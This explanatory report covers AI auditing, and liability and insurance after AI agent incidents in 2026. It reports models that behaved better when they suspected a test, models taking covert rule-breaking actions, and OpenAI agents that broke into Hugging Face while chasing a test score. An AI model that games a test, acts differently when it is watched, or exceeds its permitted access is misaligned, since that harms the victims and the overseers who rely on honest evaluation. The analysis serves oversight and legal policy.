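There is evidence that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. Researchers from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and OpenAI trained two models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in one of them fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they believed they were in a test and more if they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

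In the Anthropic incidents of 2026, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. Auditors have to consider both mistakes. A model might behave well in an audit because it suspects a test, then cause harm during real work because it wrongly suspects that it is being tested again.

Auditors could sample records of a model's ordinary work, where there is no test for the model to detect. That requires access to private data and, because there are so many records, help from other AI models. It also finds misbehaviour only after it has happened, so it works best if the first cases are minor. More realistic tests help too, but AISI found in July that connecting a test to the internet to make it realistic can itself cause an incident.

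### Too few auditors

An auditor used by several companies can pass the same mistake to all of them. Irregular's faulty test environment affected four developers at once. METR, a small organisation, has run assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the accord's six signatories. If the six companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, most will probably turn to the few groups they know, and a blind spot in one of those groups would then affect several companies' safety claims.

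Accounting had five dominant firms until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron. More than 2,000 public companies had to find another auditor, many in the same few months. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong financial incentive not to upset the client.

Changing auditors regularly would help with both blind spots and loyalty, but the Illinois Senate's text does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor. Suppose each audit firm has a one in two chance of missing a particular fault, and a firm that misses it once will keep missing it. The chance that the fault survives three years of audits is one in two if the company keeps the same firm, and one in eight if it uses a different firm each year. The lower figure assumes that the three firms miss things for different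 reasons. If they all rely on the same AI model to read the records, as the investigators at OpenAI largely had to, the chance could be close to one in two again. Each new firm would also need time to learn the company's systems.

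## Who pays when an AI system causes a security incident?

No number of audits will catch every fault, and when a missed fault led to a break-in in 2026, the victim mostly paid for the clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt its servers at its own expense, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Stone notes that Australian taxpayers may have paid part of the cost of someone else's research.

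Liability law decides whether victims can recover such costs from whoever caused them. It also affects how careful companies are, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent, but one whose tyre bursts without warning probably isn't. Product liability covers defective goods. Someone burned by an exploding kettle has to show that the kettle was defective, but usually not that the manufacturer was careless. Strict liability covers a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, so a tiger's owner has to pay for a mauling no matter how good the cage was.

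| Route | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises | What reasonable care would have been |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | OpenAI never sold the main model |
| Strict liability | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | Courts have not classed AI development this way |

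The table gives the elements of negligence that a former US trade official listed at a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, as reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026). Product liability is less certain for software than for physical products because US courts have disagreed on whether software is a product. When a design is alleged to be faulty, many US courts also ask whether a safer one was reasonably available, which comes close to asking whether the company was careful.

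Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and trained them carefully. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its staff had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so there is no wrongdoer whose acts the company is liable for.

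Extending the employer rule to agents would have the odd result that developers could escape liability for the most alarming kind of misbehaviour, in which an agent pursues a goal its developer never intended. Under that rule, a nightclub pays when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not when the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The July agents were pursuing the test score OpenAI had set them, so OpenAI would probably have been liable. An agent pursuing a goal of its own would be more like the bouncer attacking a rival, and its developer could avoid paying unless the law imposed strict liability.

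### How opacity helps the defendant

Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, so a victim might struggle to prove fault. Evidence published in August makes a negligence claim look stronger, because OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the June alert. Ordinary negligence law might therefore be enough, which makes the case a weaker argument for strict liability than it first seemed. But outsiders know about the alert only because OpenAI disclosed it and let independent researchers in, and the next developer may not do the same.

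Proving that the carelessness caused the harm can be even harder. Suppose a test leads to a break-in 90 times in 100 without live monitoring and 50 times in 100 with it. A developer runs the test without monitoring, and an agent breaks into a company. The chance that monitoring would have prevented that break-in is 40 in 90, or 44 per cent. Civil courts generally require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so the company would lose its case. If the developer ran the test this way 100 times, it would cause 40 extra break-ins and might not pay for any of them.

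The victim also can't easily measure such percentages, because only the developer can re-run the model. A court could order OpenAI to restore the research model it shut down after July, but re-running it would take experts, computing power and a copy of the original test environment.

Under a California law known as AB 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. According to the Independent Tribune, the company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm or that others share the blame.

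Foreseeability, at least, is becoming easier to prove, because each incident that a company discloses makes the next one harder to call a surprise. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not.

Liability doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI identified itself. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pays for its own server with its own cryptocurrency and has no traceable owner. Nobody has documented such an agent, but criminals who hide their identity by using stolen accounts already cause the same problem. Often the only defendant their victims can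 realistically sue is the company that failed to keep the criminals out.

### Could the victims of 2026 recover their losses?

Hugging Face's losses were mostly staff time and rebuilding, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, workmen digging up a road cut the power to a steelworks. The court made their employer pay for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and for the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on four more batches that the steelworks could not melt while the power was off. Judges worry that without such a limit, one careless act could lead to endless claims. US courts apply similar rules, with exceptions that vary by state. Since the July agents destroyed almost nothing, Hugging Face would have to argue that altering a server counts as damaging property, or that an exception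 applies.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, seems to suit Hugging Face better in some ways, but a claim requires a violation of the act, which generally means that someone intended the unauthorised access. The act also rules out claims for negligently designed software. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets victims sue and defines "loss" to include the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems. The loss need only reach $5,000 in a year, and Hugging Face has until July 2028 to file a claim.

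Contract law compensates for financial loss, and Mondaq suggests that when an agent misbehaves on a platform, breach of the platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim. GitHub confirmed that the agent in the AI Security Institute's July test had broken its terms. But the July agents at Hugging Face used other people's accounts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI breached any terms it had itself agreed to. Services Australia may have had no contract with OpenAI covering the portal.

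Contracts also often limit what a customer can recover. Suppose a firm pays a software supplier $12,000 a year under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. If a break-in through that supplier costs the firm $500,000, it recovers at most 2.4 per cent of its loss. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta limited its liability to single-digit millions. A cap often doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

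Services Australia might do slightly better under Australian law. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and neighbouring growers lost their export market although their own crops were healthy. Australia's highest court let them recover this purely financial loss, partly because the company knew of the risk to such growers, who could do nothing to protect themselves. OpenAI would reply that a website's owner can improve the site's security. The agency would also have to quantify its loss, and officials could not give Stone a figure.

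People whose data an intruder copied usually have to show that the copying harmed them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages in federal court. Someone whose stolen address has not been misused may therefore get nothing.

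People whose data is stolen tend to sue the company that held it, because the company is easier to find than the thief. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports a typical case, in which a Californian sued OpenAI and an analytics supplier after hackers obtained users' names, email addresses and locations. No AI system carried out the attack, but the claim would be much the same if one had.

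### Europe's new product rules

Consumers in the EU will soon have an easier route to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The old rules will still apply to products already on sale by then. The directive's original text gave 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date.

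The directive expressly treats software as a product, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier when a system is opaque:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
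- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.
- A company can't exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it by pointing out that a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

These rules would help the victim in the monitoring example above, who could show only a 44 per cent probability of a link. It is uncertain whether a court would call that "likely", but the company would at least have to hand over its test records.

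The directive is narrow, however. Only individuals can claim, so neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could use it. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property and data used only for work. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but a wedding photographer could not claim for a lost business archive. The directive also doesn't cover copying data without damaging it, so most victims of data theft would have to rely on data protection law.

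Developers also have defences. A company is not liable for a model it never placed on the EU market or put into service there, so OpenAI would probably not be liable for its research model. A company is also not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for language models, because developers have no reliable way to find every harmful tendency. But it is narrower for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product.

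The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped any victim, including a company, get evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that a developer's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses in the EU therefore depend on each country's ordinary negligence rules, which offer little of this help.

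### The Morris worm and criminal intent

In August Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the July break-in differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, who received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

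On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "intentionally" applied to the unauthorised access, not to the harm that followed. Morris met the intent requirement because he had meant the worm to enter strangers' computers.

The same reasoning makes OpenAI hard to prosecute. Morris intended the access and misjudged its effects, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to break into test targets and misjudged where they would go. Nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew at the time that they had. The Morris court also cited a Senate report, according to which Congress did not mean to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

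Some lawyers think a prosecution is possible. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company may be reckless if it switches off safeguards on a capable hacking model and leaves it any connection to the outside, and that one of the act's offences covers recklessness. The weakness of this argument is that the offence requires that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. The paper's other main precedent, a case in which Porsche sent a software update that damaged a car's system, also involved a human decision that led directly to the access.

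A developer would face much greater legal risk if its staff discovered that an agent was inside a stranger's system and let it continue, because from then on it would be hard to call the access accidental.

US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability, so a court would only have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. This is close to a negligence test, which is a low bar for a crime that could carry a prison sentence.

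### Why a company might not pay for safety

Suppose a developer's work has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Better monitoring would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, reducing the expected harm to $20 million. Society would avoid $80 million of expected harm a year for $50 million, so the developer should buy the monitoring.

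If the developer has only $2 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that however much harm it does. That limit lowers its expected loss from $20 million a year to $4 million, so it is better off not buying the monitoring. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay the full amount.

| Developer's assets | Claims that succeed | Developer's yearly saving | Worth spending $50 million? |
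|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | All | $16 million | No |
| $6.25 billion | All | $50 million | Breaks even |
| $10 billion or more | All | $80 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | Half | $40 million | No |

In the last row, even the richest company doesn't buy the monitoring, because it expects to win half its cases. In this example, no company would buy it because of liability alone unless victims won at least 62.5 per cent of their cases. Opacity can therefore weaken the incentive as much as a lack of assets does. Opacity probably matters more for the largest developers, which could pay $10 billion but might never have to.

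### Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cheapest ways to reduce them. It also saves administrative work, because the courts act only after harm has happened. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or would often escape being sued.

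All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Developers know their systems far better than any regulator does, but the worst harms could exceed their assets, and opacity helps them avoid paying. Shavell concluded that regulation and liability should work together. In the example, a regulator could require the $50 million monitoring, which the smaller firm would not buy voluntarily. Liability would still give the firm a reason to take a further $1 million precaution that the regulator did not know about, if the firm expected to save more than that.

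Shavell also showed, in a companion paper, that the required standard can be lower when liability applies as well, because liability pushes some companies to exceed it. Meeting the standard should therefore not automatically protect a company from being sued, because if it did, companies would do only the minimum.

### Weil's proposal

Weil would rely more on liability, combining strict liability for frontier developers with compulsory insurance and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Courts normally use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge developers for disasters that might have happened but did not.

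Suppose a careless test has a one in ten chance of causing a small break-in that costs $5 million, and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but nobody could collect $1 trillion from the developer afterwards. A court could instead add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the small break-in happens. The developer would then pay an extra $100 million on average, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe, and would take the larger risk into account.

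The idea is clever but hard to apply. If a jury thought the catastrophe had a one in 100,000 chance instead, the payment would fall to $100 million, and no evidence could settle which figure was right. The payment in the example is also 200 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the constitutional objection, and questions whether such a noisy signal would make developers more careful.

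Weil notes that most AI rules apply only once a company releases a model, and that the July agents were part of an internal test. Weil therefore wants the insurance requirement to start when a company begins using a model internally, or earlier. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable when an AI does something that would be a civil wrong for a human and no user or intermediary was at fault. Developers would be liable even if they had been careful.

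### Can insurers fill the gap?

Compulsory insurance would help the smaller firm in the example behave like a larger one. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million a year without the monitoring and about $20 million with it. The firm would buy the monitoring, because spending $50 million on it would save $80 million on the premium. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the monitoring is in place and how well it works. If the insurer charges careful and careless firms the same premium, the incentive disappears, so insurers will need good audits at least as much as regulators do.

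Insurers are also wary of losses that happen together. Suppose each failure costs $1 million in the earlier example of 1,000 organisations with an average of ten failures a year. The average payout is then $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a reserve of $25 million will almost never run out. If they all come from one shared AI model, the insurer needs $1 billion for the one year in a hundred when everyone claims. The insurer would have to charge much more for the same average loss, or refuse cover.

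Some insurers are refusing to cover harm from AI. In 2025, large insurers including AIG asked regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general business policies. A company's policy may therefore not cover an incident caused by an AI agent. Even without an AI exclusion, payment can take years. Merck's insurers refused to pay for losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war, and the case was settled only in January 2024, after Merck had won in court.

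Insurance also stops being useful beyond a certain size of disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that no company can insure against human extinction, but that precautions against smaller catastrophes may also reduce that risk. It suggests that governments, which would pay for the largest disasters anyway, could charge developers a premium in advance.

### The nuclear precedent

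The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without that coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined insurance with a limit on liability. Under the current version, the owner of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the costs exceed that total, Congress decides what to do.

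Under this arrangement, victims can be paid even if the plant's owner goes bankrupt, and after a serious accident the owner gives up many of the usual legal defences. Because every owner pays for a disaster at any plant, each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The US system has never had to cover a disaster that cost more than its limit. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion and many times the US limit. Critics see the limit as a hidden subsidy because the public bears the risk of the largest accidents.

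*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends that frontier AI developers carry strict but limited liability for catastrophic events, along with compulsory insurance. Only the developers would be liable, which would simplify claims because victims would not have to work out which supplier was at fault. But it would also protect careless suppliers, such as a testing firm that misconfigured its internet connection.

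Sharing a loss would be harder for the AI industry, because the United States has more than 90 nuclear reactors but only a handful of frontier AI developers. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to raise $16 billion in equal shares, each would owe about $2.7 billion. Google could pay that easily, but it might seriously hurt a younger company that is still losing money. Nuclear engineers can also use decades of operating records to estimate how a reactor might fail, whereas the most capable AI models are often less than a year old.

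### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want a judge to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each already has. The groups are not asking for compensation. Their complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic told the US financial regulator that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

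The claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties who have lost money or property seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices, but not damages. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, says the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough to bring the case, because California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

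The plaintiffs are much less likely to get the ban. A judge would have to decide how to measure whether one model is more capable than another, and would be setting national policy for an industry based on harms that have mostly not happened. The companies can also argue that such decisions belong to lawmakers. The suit could still have an effect if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal records.

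California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a narrower case against OpenAI on 16 November, calling the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public safety, and of misleading people about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

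California wants changes to OpenAI's practices, the profits from the practices it calls risky, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint mentions more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. If each misleading statement to a customer counted, it could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of a medical implant, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

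None of that money would go to Hugging Face. But the state does not have to show that Hugging Face suffered a loss that negligence law recognises, so it avoids several obstacles the company would face.

### Slower innovation, open models and candour

One objection to stricter liability is that it would slow AI development and help China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) warns of a chilling effect and compares Hawley's plan to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to escape. The comparison works when a criminal directs an agent, but it fits the July incident badly because the AI system acted without a criminal directing it.

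Studies of medical devices suggest that liability can slow innovation but also shift it towards safety. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical implants dropped sharply after lawsuits in the early 1990s made material suppliers afraid of being sued. In a separate study, they found that inventors patented fewer medical devices in US states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. A small developer that can't get insurance is more likely to be pushed out of the market than a large one, which would leave fewer competing models and make everyone more dependent on them.

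Open models, which anyone can download and change, are the hardest case. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, withdraw a faulty version or switch off a user's access. Panellists at the discussion Keith reported also noted that responsibility is hard to assign when several parties have modified a model. Strict liability might stop companies from publishing such models, which defenders sometimes need, as Hugging Face did in July. But attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product.

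The objection most relevant to security is that companies will disclose less if their disclosures help people to sue them. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) praised OpenAI's decision to publish details of the July break-in and expects such openness to become more important. Four months later, California was suing OpenAI partly over incidents that it had itself reported, and other developers will have noticed. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks and approve the precautions before switching off any safeguard, since a documented analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. Liability may therefore lead companies to keep better internal records but disclose less to the public.

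Limited immunity for people who report incidents, as in aviation, would reduce this problem. US law has two other useful models. Courts generally can't treat a repair made after an accident as proof that the owner was negligent, so owners can fix a broken stair without admitting fault. Victims of a plane crash also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a damages claim, although they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule could keep a developer's published analysis of an incident out of court while letting victims obtain the original logs.
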